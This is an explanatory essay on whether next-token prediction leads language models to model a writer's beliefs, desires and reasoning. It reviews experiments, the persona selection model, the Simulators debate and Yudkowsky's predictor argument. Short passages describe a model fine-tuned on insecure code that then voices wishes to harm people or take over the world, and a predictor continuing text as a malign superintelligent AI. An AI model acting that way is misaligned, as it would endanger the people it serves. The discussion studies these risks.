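Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia about a small universe, described by propositions such as "cats are mammals". The encyclopedia has three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, and each type of author is equally likely to write it.

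Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state, here 512 numbers. The text contained no labels for the authors' types. Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author and 33 per cent with a B-type author. The other 36 per cent mixed the two sets as only an O-type author would.

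As evidence for C1, he trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token, and the probe identified the author's type in 98 per cent of new articles. For C2, he started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

The 98 per cent accuracy is close to the best possible if we assume that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that each token is one proposition. An A-type author then picks any given A proposition twice as often as an O-type author, who has twice as many to choose from. One A proposition rules out a B-type author and makes the odds 2 to 1 for A over O. After five in a row, the odds are 32 to 1. A perfect reader would make a mistake only when an O-type author happened to choose all five from the same set, which occurs in one O-type article in 16,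 or one article in 48 overall. That reader would be 97.9 per cent accurate, so on these assumptions the hidden state held practically all the information about the author that the text contained.

Training rewarded the network for inferring an author's type, because identifying an author as A-type ruled out half the propositions and so reduced the prediction loss by 1 bit for each proposition in the article.

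### Beliefs or a label

The result shows that a network can learn to infer a hidden author from text alone, which the argument from missing intents seemed to rule out. It is less clear that the network inferred a belief. If the two sets were instead sentences about gardening and sentences about sailing, and the O-type authors had both hobbies, the statistics of the articles and the network's task would be the same. To do that task perfectly, the network only has to remember how many propositions it has read and whether they came from one set or both.

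In this report's terms, the encyclopedia demonstrates grade 1, with a type that happens to be defined by a list of beliefs. A network that predicts which sentences an author will assert could be said to infer the author's beliefs if a belief in such a small world is just a readiness to assert certain sentences, but Andreas's own account of belief requires more. In a footnote, he describes an agent's belief as a part of its state that depends strongly on what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that is independent of the observations but strongly related to the agent's actions. The encyclopedia's authors observe nothing, and they all have the same aim, which is to list what they believe.

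An experiment on grade 2 would need to vary authors' beliefs and desires separately and hold out some combinations for testing. For example, the network might see honest and dishonest authors during training, then have to predict a dishonest author whose particular beliefs had appeared only in honest articles. The number of author types also matters, because a network can store a label for each of three types, but 20 independent yes-or-no beliefs give over a million possible authors. To predict all of them after seeing only 10,000 articles, the network would have to represent the beliefs one by one or in some other compact form.

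### Three cases from real models

Andreas supports his claims with three earlier experiments, one each on intentions, beliefs and desires. All three used models that are now old, and none fully separates the writer from the text.

**The sentiment neuron.** In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time, without being given the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding tone, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

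Andreas takes the unit to represent an intention to express an attitude. The network used the unit when generating text, which is evidence of the causal link in C2. But an earlier classifier, trained on labelled reviews and using short sequences of words, had reached 91.9 per cent, so the wording largely revealed the attitude. In an ordinary review, the tone of the text is also nearly the same as the writer's attitude. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of the review's local sentiment, and suggest that the network did less well on whole documents because it concentrated on the last few sentences. A unit that tracked only the tone of recent sentences would have behaved the same way.

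*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) provides the evidence on beliefs. The researchers took BART and T5, networks trained to restore damaged text, and trained them further on two kinds of passage: instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and transcripts of text adventure games. They then used probes to try to read off the current state of each object, including changes that the text only implied. For example, if a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is now empty.

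Andreas reports accuracy of up to 97 per cent, but that figure is for single objects in the adventure games, where guessing each object's most common final state was right 82 per cent of the time. The probe recovered the complete state of a game in at most 54 per cent of cases, and the complete state of the beakers in 14 per cent.

The intervention is more informative. Li and colleagues took a passage in which someone had emptied the first beaker, and replaced the network's activity for the second beaker with its activity from another passage, in which the second beaker was empty. After this change, 75 per cent of the instructions T5 generated made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the two unaltered passages. Andreas overstates the result in saying that the models never poured from a beaker edited to be empty. About 15 per cent of T5's instructions, and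 35 per cent of BART's, were inconsistent with the second beaker being empty.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis, casts some doubt on how much the networks had learned. It evaluated models by their predictions instead of by probes and got results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Models tracked states and predicted text better when descriptions of the beakers' contents were added to the training text, so they had evidently not learned to track the states as well as they could from the instructions alone.

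Even a perfect result would have shown only that the model tracks the world described, since the writers of these passages had no false beliefs. The facts and the writer's beliefs differ only when the writer is wrong, for instance when someone tells a colleague to pour from a beaker that a third person has secretly emptied. A model that tracked only the facts would wrongly give that instruction a low probability.

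**Truthful and untruthful prompts.** Andreas's evidence on desires comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered the questions after different introductions. The default was a set of ordinary trivia questions with answers. A "helpful" introduction attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about them, and a "harmful" one contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience on unrelated subjects. Andreas reads the results as showing that the model answers more truthfully when the context describes an author who wants to be truthful.

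He gives the share of true answers as roughly 38 per cent with the default introduction, 58 per cent with the helpful one and under 20 per cent with the harmful one. The results table in *TruthfulQA* puts the default at only 20 per cent, so the helpful introduction's effect looks larger than he reported. But the test also counts "I have no comment" as true. The table separates out the answers that were informative as well:

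| Introduction | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Only about 3 of the 38 points that the helpful introduction added came from answers that told the reader something true. The rest came from evasive answers. A model could plausibly predict that a careful professor would be cautious, but this one hardly became better at telling truths from common errors. It also didn't have to infer the professor's goal, because the introduction stated it.

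The harmful introduction is better evidence, although Andreas emphasizes it less. The model gave as many informative answers as before, but a smaller share of them were true. Conspiracy theories on one subject had made false claims on other subjects more likely, as propositions from one set made others from that set more likely in the encyclopedia. This fits a model that infers what sort of author wrote the text, but it also fits one that has learned which claims tend to appear together.

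### What Andreas concedes

Andreas states most of the limits. He writes that the experiments show narrow slices of beliefs, desires and intentions that are useful for particular tasks, not general-purpose representations of them. All the experiments used English, which dominated the training data of the strongest models, and he expects the inferences to be weaker or absent in languages with less text. He cites two studies in which models had trouble with negation and with working out what a phrase refers to when there were distracting alternatives. He also allows that a purely syntactic model might yet explain the entity results, in which case they would not count against the view that patterns are enough.

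He offers three reasons why the inference fails. First, a writer's intent is hidden and unlabelled in the training data, and earlier attempts to learn grammar from unlabelled sentences often produced the wrong structure. A few dozen labelled examples improved those results dramatically, so he suggests annotating some documents with their writers' beliefs and goals. Second, models in 2022 could take in only a few thousand tokens at once, and a person's full set of beliefs and desires would need far more. Later models accept much longer inputs. Third, choosing what to say in order to reach a goal can require searching through many possible plans, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't in general do in one forward pass.

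He acknowledges that his theory of why people write is also a simplification. Some text has no particular communicative purpose, and automated processes produce some of it. A server log, for example, can be predicted from the state of the machine without reference to beliefs or desires.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, give the current statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They do not claim the idea is original, and they cite Andreas among its sources. They propose that pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in the training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of a chatbot are mostly talking to that character.

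In pre-training, accurate prediction seems to require understanding. Marks and colleagues argue that a model must understand multi-digit multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and must similarly understand the people in a story to continue it. Their example is a passage completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been pursuing it himself. He has to choose between helping a friend and his own ambition, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

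They write that generating this text requires modeling the beliefs, intentions and desires of Linda and David, and add in brackets "and of the story's implicit author". The example is therefore mainly about the characters. But David has only the plans the author gives him. He might have told Linda about the conflict of interest if the story were for a training course on business ethics, or forged her references if it were a thriller. To predict what he does, a model has to estimate what kind of story somebody is writing, as well as what an ambitious man would do.

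"Requires" is also too strong, because stories about betraying a friend for a promotion are common enough that a model could have learned how they usually go. The narrator even states what Linda doesn't know and what David's dilemma is. A harder test would be a story whose ending depends on what the characters know but that never mentions what they know.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents by one speaker. This also differs slightly from what Andreas meant by a writer's beliefs and desires. Style belongs to grade 1 and values are closer to grade 2, but a persona doesn't include what the writer wants from a particular letter, since that may change with the next one. The paper treats it as a hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate personas.

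Evidence from model internals suggests that models have representations they could use for this inference before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that representations of four personas appeared early in the training of the base model OLMo-3 7B and remained stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from base models as well as from their post-trained versions. However, most of the evidence Marks and colleagues collect concerns chatbots.

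Their leading example is a group of experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. Someone who adds security flaws to code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. They point out that the effect disappears when users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, because the same code is then evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions.

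The comparison is good evidence that the supposed purpose of the code matters as well as the code itself, but it doesn't show how. When the prompt explicitly requests insecure code, the network may learn to give it on request without inferring anything about the kind of person who would write it. The theory that the network infers the writer's character is also easier to apply after the fact than before. Most insecure code comes from careless or inexperienced programmers, so the theory could also have explained a fine-tuned model that merely became sloppy.

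Mistakes don't test the theory well either. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few adults who are good at mathematics would make. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a network that is trying to simulate a competent character but lacks the ability. This may be right, but it means that even very unhuman behaviour can count as a poor simulation of a person rather than as evidence that there is no simulation.

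Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The possibilities they consider range from a network that has alien goals of its own and only plays the part of the Assistant to one that runs the character as an operating system would and has no goals itself. They also consider a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that switches between characters and so pursues a goal that none of the characters has. They don't think the available evidence strongly favours any of these, and they expect that heavier post-training could create goals that belong to no persona.

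These doubts are mainly about post-trained models. Marks and colleagues treat base models as predictors without goals, and set aside the more extreme view that even a base model is an agent. One of their doubts, however, brings back the author they had left out of consideration. A network might be simulating a whole story in which a helpful assistant is slowly corrupted, like the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant would not intend to turn bad, and a complete description of its beliefs and goals would not predict that it will. The implied author or the story itself would explain the change.

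## The view that prediction means simulating the writer

Marks and colleagues describe pre-training as learning to simulate characters. The word "simulate" entered this debate largely through *Simulators*, a 2022 essay that was published under the pseudonym janus and grew out of work at the AI company Conjecture. Readers still disagree about whether the essay makes a modest claim about the text a model produces or a bold one about what happens inside the model.

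### Laws and simulacra

According to janus, models such as GPT-3 didn't fit the usual categories of AI. An agent acts to bring about some goal, but a base model will continue a speech for a policy as readily as a speech against it. An oracle tries to give true answers, but log loss rewards a model for predicting a false answer wherever the writer would have given one. Behaviour cloning, in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions, comes closer, but a language model learns from many people and can continue openings that none of them wrote.

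The network, janus argues, is like a law of physics. A law determines how any state of the world turns into the next one, and it applies equally to rocks, storms and people, though only the people have goals. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the law is the network's rule for assigning probabilities to the next token. Each time a program samples a token and adds it to the text, the state advances one step. The writers and characters who appear in the text evolve under this law, and janus calls them simulacra and the network the simulator. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern called a glider travels across the grid although the rules don't mention gliders. A character in generated text is supposed to be like the glider.

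On this view, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows that one simulacrum failed, but another prompt might produce one that succeeds. The model is like the laws of physics and the simulacrum is like a student, whose failed exam is evidence about the student rather than about physics. As evidence, janus cites a result in which reordering the examples in a prompt raised accuracy by up to 30 per cent.

The analogy is weakest here, as janus partly acknowledges, because laws and states play different roles in physics and in language models. A student's knowledge of French history is in the student's brain, which is part of the physical state. A ten-word prompt that introduces a French historian contains hardly any history, so whatever the simulated historian gets right has to come from the network's weights, which are part of the law. A simulacrum can therefore perform below the network's ability but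 not above it.

This limit is part of janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) adopts the thesis and illustrates it with the hero of a story. The network gives enemies a high probability because stories usually have them. This improves its predictions but harms the hero.

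### From log loss to simulation

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

p(whole text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Log loss is lowest when every next-token probability is right, and then their product, the probability of the whole text, is right too. Sampling from such a network would produce each possible text with the same probability as the process that generated the training data, so no statistical test could distinguish the two sources. Janus therefore calls prediction under log loss the simulation objective, and expects sampled text to become harder to distinguish from real text as the loss falls.

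Training also gives the network no reward for influencing what comes next, because the next word in the context is always the one the real writer chose. For this reason, janus argues against imagining an agent inside the model that wants to predict well and would therefore prefer easy text. Other training methods do create pressure to make the task easier. For example, janus mentions an image generator, trained to fool a second network, that drew characters in poses that hid their hands because hands are difficult to draw.

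The argument from log loss concerns only the model's output. It would apply equally to an impossibly large table listing the right probabilities for every context.

### How text unfolds and how the writer thinks

A network might simulate a writer in either of two senses. It might have learned how such a writer's text unfolds, which is compatible with any of the three grades and even with the view that patterns in text are enough. Or it might run the writer's thinking, which is grade 3. One defender of the essay explains the difference with weather forecasting. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates what happens in each. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It makes forecasts without calculating the physics, which takes far less computation. On this defender's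 reading, janus claims only that language models resemble GraphCast.

The claims in the essay differ in what they need:

| Claim in *Simulators* | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| The network doesn't share its characters' goals | Learn how text unfolds, at any grade |
| A different prompt can bring out different abilities | Respond to signs of who is writing (grade 1) |
| Characters act on their own goals, even characters that never appeared in the training text | Predict from a writer's or character's goals (grade 2) |
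| Characters can plan and solve problems, up to the limit of the network's power | Reach the answers a capable person would reach (weak grade 3), in one forward pass or on the page |
| Records of human behaviour may be enough to reconstruct a human-level intelligence | Do the same for nearly everything people think about |

None of them requires the strong form of grade 3, in which the network follows the writer's own steps. The essay describes the simulations as behavioural and treats copying a brain as unnecessary.

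According to janus, training gives the network an incentive to reverse-engineer the "physics" of its training text, which could mean recovering the process that produced that text. But janus also notes that the text leaves out most of what led a writer to the next word, and that several different rules may fit the training text equally well but predict new text differently.

### Sutskever and the wiser person

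In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a next-token predictor might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said you could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and it could probably extrapolate even if no such person existed. He said that predicting the next token well requires you to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", and he thought that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction.

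Inferring a writer's thoughts and feelings is grade 2, but Sutskever's reply to Patel requires more. If the imagined person is wiser than anyone who wrote the training text, the network has to work out for itself what that person would conclude. Training never checks such a conclusion, because no document contains it, and it rewards predicting ordinary people, including their mistakes. Low log loss on human text therefore doesn't show whether a network can generalize beyond its sources.

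The essay makes a similar claim, but the evidence janus offered for it turned out to be weak. janus cited Decision Transformer, a system that learns from recorded behaviour and then generates behaviour to match a requested score, which had supposedly reached the best available results after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run separate experiments with the system replied that, on a set of simulated movement tasks, it performed only 4 per cent as well after training on random behaviour as it did after training on expert behaviour.

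Sutskever was more cautious when he spoke to Patel again in November 2025. He still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but said that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He also recalled a patient who lost his emotions to brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever wasn't sure that pre-training could give a network whatever this man had lost. So a trained network may not have recovered people's thoughts and feelings from text, even if that is possible in principle.

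### The simulator hypothesis

Bereska and Gavves state the strongest version of this view, which they call the simulator hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to predict text "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation if optimized sufficiently strongly". They argue that to predict a conversation, a model may need to simulate the thought processes that led the speakers to say what they said. This argument supports only the possibility that a model needs to simulate those processes, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

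Taken literally, the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone throws a die and types each result. The tumbling of the die helps determine each number, but the text gives no information about the angle or speed of the throw. The best possible predictor gives each number a probability of one sixth and has a loss of 2.58 bits per throw, and further optimization would not make it simulate the tumbling. Much of what happens in a writer's head likewise leaves too little trace in the text to be worth modeling.

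Even when the text contains enough information, as with 19 × 23, a network that calculates the answer another way predicts it as well as one that uses the pupil's method. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the writer's own method is usually the simplest one that gives the right probabilities, so training will tend to find it. Only evidence from inside networks could support this argument, because it is about what they actually learn.

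Bereska and Gavves suggest that language models could be a basis for emulating human cognition without copying the brain's biology, since models already simulate human cognitive functions. This proposal seems to need something close to the strong form of grade 3, because an emulation that matched people's answers on familiar problems but used different steps might depart from human reasoning on an unfamiliar one.

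### Modeling the surroundings of a text

Evan Hubinger and colleagues give a more careful account in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They argue that a predictor can't model the author alone, because what people write depends on their surroundings. But each added detail about the world improves accuracy less, so they expect a network to model a text's immediate surroundings most closely and things with less causal connection to it more roughly. In predicting a restaurant review, for example, a network would gain a lot from modeling the diner's opinion of the soup, but it would lose little by ignoring the cook's quarrel with a supplier, which matters only if it spoiled the soup.

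The same reasoning applies to the writer's thoughts. The diner's opinion shapes the next sentence, but the memories that led to that opinion may hardly affect the wording. Diminishing returns therefore favour a rough model of the writer's beliefs and goals over a full simulation of the writer's thinking, except where the thinking determines the words, as it does when the writer does arithmetic.

The paper considers several things a trained network might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of people, and an agent. It uses inference about hidden causes as a way of thinking about prediction. When a reader questioned this, one author replied that he didn't expect the network literally to work that way.

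Hubinger and colleagues hope to get useful work from a predictor by describing circumstances in which someone would have written it. They warn that asking for more makes those circumstances less likely, which increases what they call simulation risk. For example, the network might attribute an extraordinary document to a malign superintelligent AI and continue it as that AI would. A grade 1 judgment about who is writing could be enough to cause this failure. For the method to succeed, the network must also produce work as good as the imagined author's, which requires at least the weak form of grade 3.

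In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a pre-trained network has "author simulator" circuitry that lets it imitate arbitrary authors, because doing so helps it predict their text. Later training gives the model a more settled personality. The scenario mentions this circuitry as background to a forecast. A network could imitate many authors through small adjustments spread over all its layers just as well as through the distinct, locatable component that the phrase suggests.

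### Many possible writers at once

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* recommends talking about predictors instead of simulators. Its main example is the opening of a news story in which Senator John McCain is seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. A few samples suggested that the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 gave a probability of about 90 per cent to the story coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The model presumably couldn't tell which staff writer was responsible or when the piece appeared. Its prediction is therefore spread over many possible writers, as in the sum over writer types, and doesn't come from simulating any one of them.

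A reader replied that he had always understood a simulation as a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text makes some of them more likely. The author agreed that this was what janus meant but thought "simulation" was a misleading word for it.

The two pictures are easy to confuse because both lead to the same probabilities for the text, as the "whilst" example shows. When both types of writer are equally likely, an ideal predictor gives "whilst" a probability of 0.5. If the program samples it, the odds become 9 to 1 for type A, and the probability of a second "whilst" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of two in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Choosing one type of writer at random and letting that writer choose both words gives 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is also 0.41. The same holds for texts of any length. Since an ideal predictor that averages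 over writers at every step produces the same texts as single, consistent writers would, a consistent voice in the output is no evidence that the network is simulating one writer's mind.

### Good prediction and poor generation

The other problem is that low loss guarantees faithful simulation only when the predictions are perfect. For example, a language model could give 1 per cent of its probability at every step to a special token that never occurs in real text, and repeat this token forever once it has appeared. On real text, this raises the model's loss by only 0.0145 bits per token. But in a sample of 1,000 tokens, the special token has a 99.996 per cent chance of appearing, and the rest of the output will then be nonsense.

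Small errors per token add up to a large error over a whole document. Over 1,000 tokens, the extra loss totals 14.5 bits, so the model gives each real document only about 1/23,000 of the probability it should have.

A second example shows that generation can fail with almost no increase in training loss. A cryptographic hash is a code that is easy to compute from a message but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose every training text starts with the hash of a random message, followed by the message itself. A network can't work out the message from the hash, so when it generates a text, the two will almost certainly not match. But it can check whether they match, and in training they always do. The network could therefore continue normally after a match and produce anything at all after a mismatch without increasing its training loss.

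Both cases are artificial. The author points to the repetitive loops that long samples from real models often fall into, but isn't confident that they are examples of the same gap. The two cases do show that a falling loss doesn't by itself make long generated texts realistic.

### Claims about the inside

A review on LessWrong, a forum where the essay appeared, calls the essay's core thesis wrong. The reviewer defines a simulator as something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and thinks GPT-4 is unlikely to produce a token that way. The reviewer compares the network to a film actor, who imitates a character without thinking as the character does. The actor thinks about the historical period, notices which scenes will be hard, and may solve a problem with modern knowledge before working out how the character could have thought of it.

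The reviewer had also seen people draw bad conclusions from the essay. Some said that models couldn't outperform people because they only simulate them. Others said that larger models would simply be more faithful simulations, so scaling them up carried almost no risk. The reviewer pointed out that language models already have broader knowledge than any living person, so the text they write doesn't correspond to any single human process.

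Defenders replied that the essay contains almost nothing about how the model works internally. They took the simulation to be the growing text, with each added token as one step. The reviewer objected that this would make almost any system a simulator, including the game-playing program AlphaZero, which plays positions forward move by move. One defender answered that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like him.

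The answer gives the word "simulator" some meaning, since imitating whoever seems to have produced the context is a distinctive ability. But imitating Carlsen's style needs only grade 1, and imitating the quality of his moves needs the weak form of grade 3. Another defender offered the rule of thumb that a base model will continue a text the way the real process most likely to have produced it would. He added that the rule fails if taken literally, because a person can multiply factors and write down the large product, and no model will recover the factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, uses such cases to argue that predicting a writer can be harder than being one.

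In a later comment, janus said that the essay mostly states obvious things and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. If so, the essay can't support conclusions about how a network reasons or how far its abilities can grow.

### Simulated or fictional characters

Philosophers have since asked what the simulated person is. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* defends realism, the view that characters in chatbot conversations have minds that persist throughout a conversation. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that these characters are fictional and generated by the model. It objects that realism can't explain how training would give a model a character's mental states, and that taking talk of simulating a character literally raises difficult conceptual questions.

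Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a related view that models play roles. For example, a model may describe how it prepares for a speech, even though it has no heart that could race or palms that could sweat. On this view, the model behaves to some degree like an agent with mental states but does not have them.

The philosopher Mallory proposed an earlier kind of fictionalism, in which people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that this overlooks the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator, since people can also pretend that a calculator is telling them something. A possible reply for the newer version is that a model, unlike a calculator, generates a character whether or not anyone pretends.

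These arguments are mainly about chatbots and their Assistant character, and they don't settle how much of a writer's reasoning a network carries out. A detective in a novel has no brain, but the novelist still has to work out who committed the murder before the detective can announce it. If a fictional mathematician in generated text reliably multiplies new pairs of numbers correctly, the multiplication has to happen in the network or in the steps written on the page. *Fictionalism about Personas* accordingly recommends that research on the internals of networks separate the model's properties from those of the characters it generates.

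## The view that prediction is a different task from being the writer

A pupil who writes "19 × 23 = 437" has to multiply, and a network that predicts 437 has to multiply too, or remember the answer. Suppose a teacher then prints a list in which each line gives a product followed by its two prime factors, such as "437, 19, 23". The teacher only had to choose 19 and 23 and multiply them, but a predictor that has read only 437 has to find its factors.

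Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, and that a network trained to predict people therefore doesn't have to think as they do. Prediction can also take less ability than writing, because many differences between writers don't show up in what they write. Computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics, makes this second point precise.

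### Where prediction takes more

Suppose a teacher multiplies two primes and prints the product before the primes, as in 437 = 19 × 23. A predictor that knows only that a two-digit prime comes after 437 has 21 candidates, for a loss of 4.4 bits. One that can factor 437 loses 1 bit on the first factor, because it doesn't know which one the teacher put first, and nothing on the second. With random primes of 150 digits each, a predictor that can't factor the product loses about 490 bits a line, and nobody has a practical method for factoring numbers of that size. If the teacher had printed the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply them. So the difficulty of prediction depends on the order of the text, although the teacher does the same work either way.

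Yudkowsky wants to show that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whoever wrote the text, though he doesn't expect any GPT to factor large products. Someone can easily forge a list of products followed by their prime factors, by picking the primes first and printing them last. Predicting a particular line that somebody else wrote is hard because the predictor has to factor the product.

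A second difference is that people work on some texts for hours or days, while the network has one forward pass for each token. Yudkowsky puts this at 200 steps for GPT-4, or however many layers it has. His example is a rap battle that a person might write in an hour and the network must predict on the fly, though a commenter pointed out that people also improvise rap battles. Other texts record facts that the writer didn't have to work out. A scientist copies a measurement into a results section, and a reporter writes down what happened that day. Predicting the number or the event may require knowing more about the world than the scientist or reporter does.

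Yudkowsky's last example is a person who, asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that has heard the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent, for a loss of only 2.3 bits on that word. The mind would need a great deal of insight to predict "mongo" this well, although the speaker needed none to say it. It could also imitate the speaker very well, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes itself.

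From this he argues against the common picture of the network as mostly a general ability to be anyone, plus a smaller component that chooses whom to be. People predict how a flint will chip without first learning to be a flint. Working out exactly who is talking may also be much harder than talking like them. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and different from it, so it would be surprising if GPTs came to think the way humans do.

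The examples show that following the writer's reasoning is sometimes not enough to predict the text. How much this matters for a trained network depends on how common such cases are, and most text puts the reasoning before the result. Worked sums usually give the factors before the product, and arguments often give at least some of their reasons before the conclusion. A network could predict such text much as a person would and fail on the prime lists, with only a small increase in its average loss.

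### Objections to the comparison

One commenter on the essay agreed that text prediction doesn't stop at the human level but thought the argument for it was wrong. Like Scott Alexander, the commenter pointed out that brains are predictors too. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which the commenter cites, matches the two cases term by term, with the next token in place of sensory input. The commenter argued that, with no limit on performance, predicting the activity of a human retina is as hard as predicting the internet, because either would require understanding nearly everything. The commenter's friend had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions.

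The commenter therefore calls the comparison a type error. "Predict the next word" is a problem with no top score, while "being a human" describes a system that solves many problems to some limited standard. Comparing them requires setting a standard for each. GPT-4 would fail at seeing well enough to live as a person, and a person would fail at predicting web text as well as GPT-4, so neither task is simply harder. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which a person can't, but that doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

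In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit applies active inference, a theory of how organisms perceive and act, to language models. He concludes that the theory fits them, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. This difference is in how information reaches the network, and we can infer little from it about how hard the network's task is.

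The commenter also objects that the lowest possible loss reveals very little about a network that is nowhere near it. People who try to predict winning lottery numbers would gain a lot by succeeding, but the size of the gain reveals nothing about how they think. A network has limited capacity, and what it learns depends on where that capacity helps most, so using it to predict the next random word would be a waste.

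The same reasoning can also support human-like thinking. People's random slips aren't worth predicting, but many mistakes are systematic, and the commenter suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to emulate the process that produced it. The pupil who drops carries is an example. So limited capacity could push a network toward the writer's method or away from it, and the training task alone doesn't determine which.

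Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the argument that AI systems trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He said he had not meant that solving the network's task perfectly is harder in principle than perfectly solving the problems humans evolved to solve, and he agreed that this claim would be false. The commenter agreed that imitation doesn't limit AI systems to the intelligence of the writers, but still thought the essay's inference from the difficulty of the task was invalid.

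In later comments collected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reviewer objected that the essay defends a more modest claim than the one in its title. The reviewer thought it obvious that the training task is a prediction task, but said the examples hardly address whether the networks themselves are predictors and not imitators. The reviewer also asked why difficulty matters if the conclusion is only that GPTs think differently, since a different task would be enough for that. A more sympathetic commenter read the essay as being about the direction of training, which keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability. Yudkowsky affirmed a similar reading, in which the task is harder than matching human performance at it.

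On that reading, the essay is right that the writers' ability doesn't cap what a network can gain by learning. A network that learned to factor six-digit products would lower its loss on the teacher's list, whether or not any writer could factor them in their head. But this doesn't support the essay's conclusion about how GPTs think, because a task with no upper limit may still reward human methods at the level a network has reached. Another reader proposed testing this by asking the model how a news story will end, and separately having it predict a person who reasons about the ending step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take, at least when it can write the steps down.

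### Where prediction takes less

A hypothetical lighthouse log has one word for each day, "fog" or "clear". One of three keepers wrote it, each equally likely. Agnes believes that drowned sailors bring the fog, and Bruno believes that cold water does, but both look out of the window every morning and write what they see. Fog comes one day in five, regardless of the day before. Carl has no theory. When he looks out and sees fog, he writes "fog" for that day and the next, and doesn't look again until the third day.

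A predictor can predict the log better by recognizing Carl, but not by telling Agnes from Bruno. However strongly Agnes and Bruno disagree, they are equally likely to write any given entry. The table gives the ideal predictions after three different openings of the log.

| Entries so far | Probability that Carl is writing | Probability of "fog" next | Probability of "fog" after that, if the next entry is "fog" |
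|---|---|---|---|
| fog, clear | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| clear, fog, clear, clear | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| fog, fog | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

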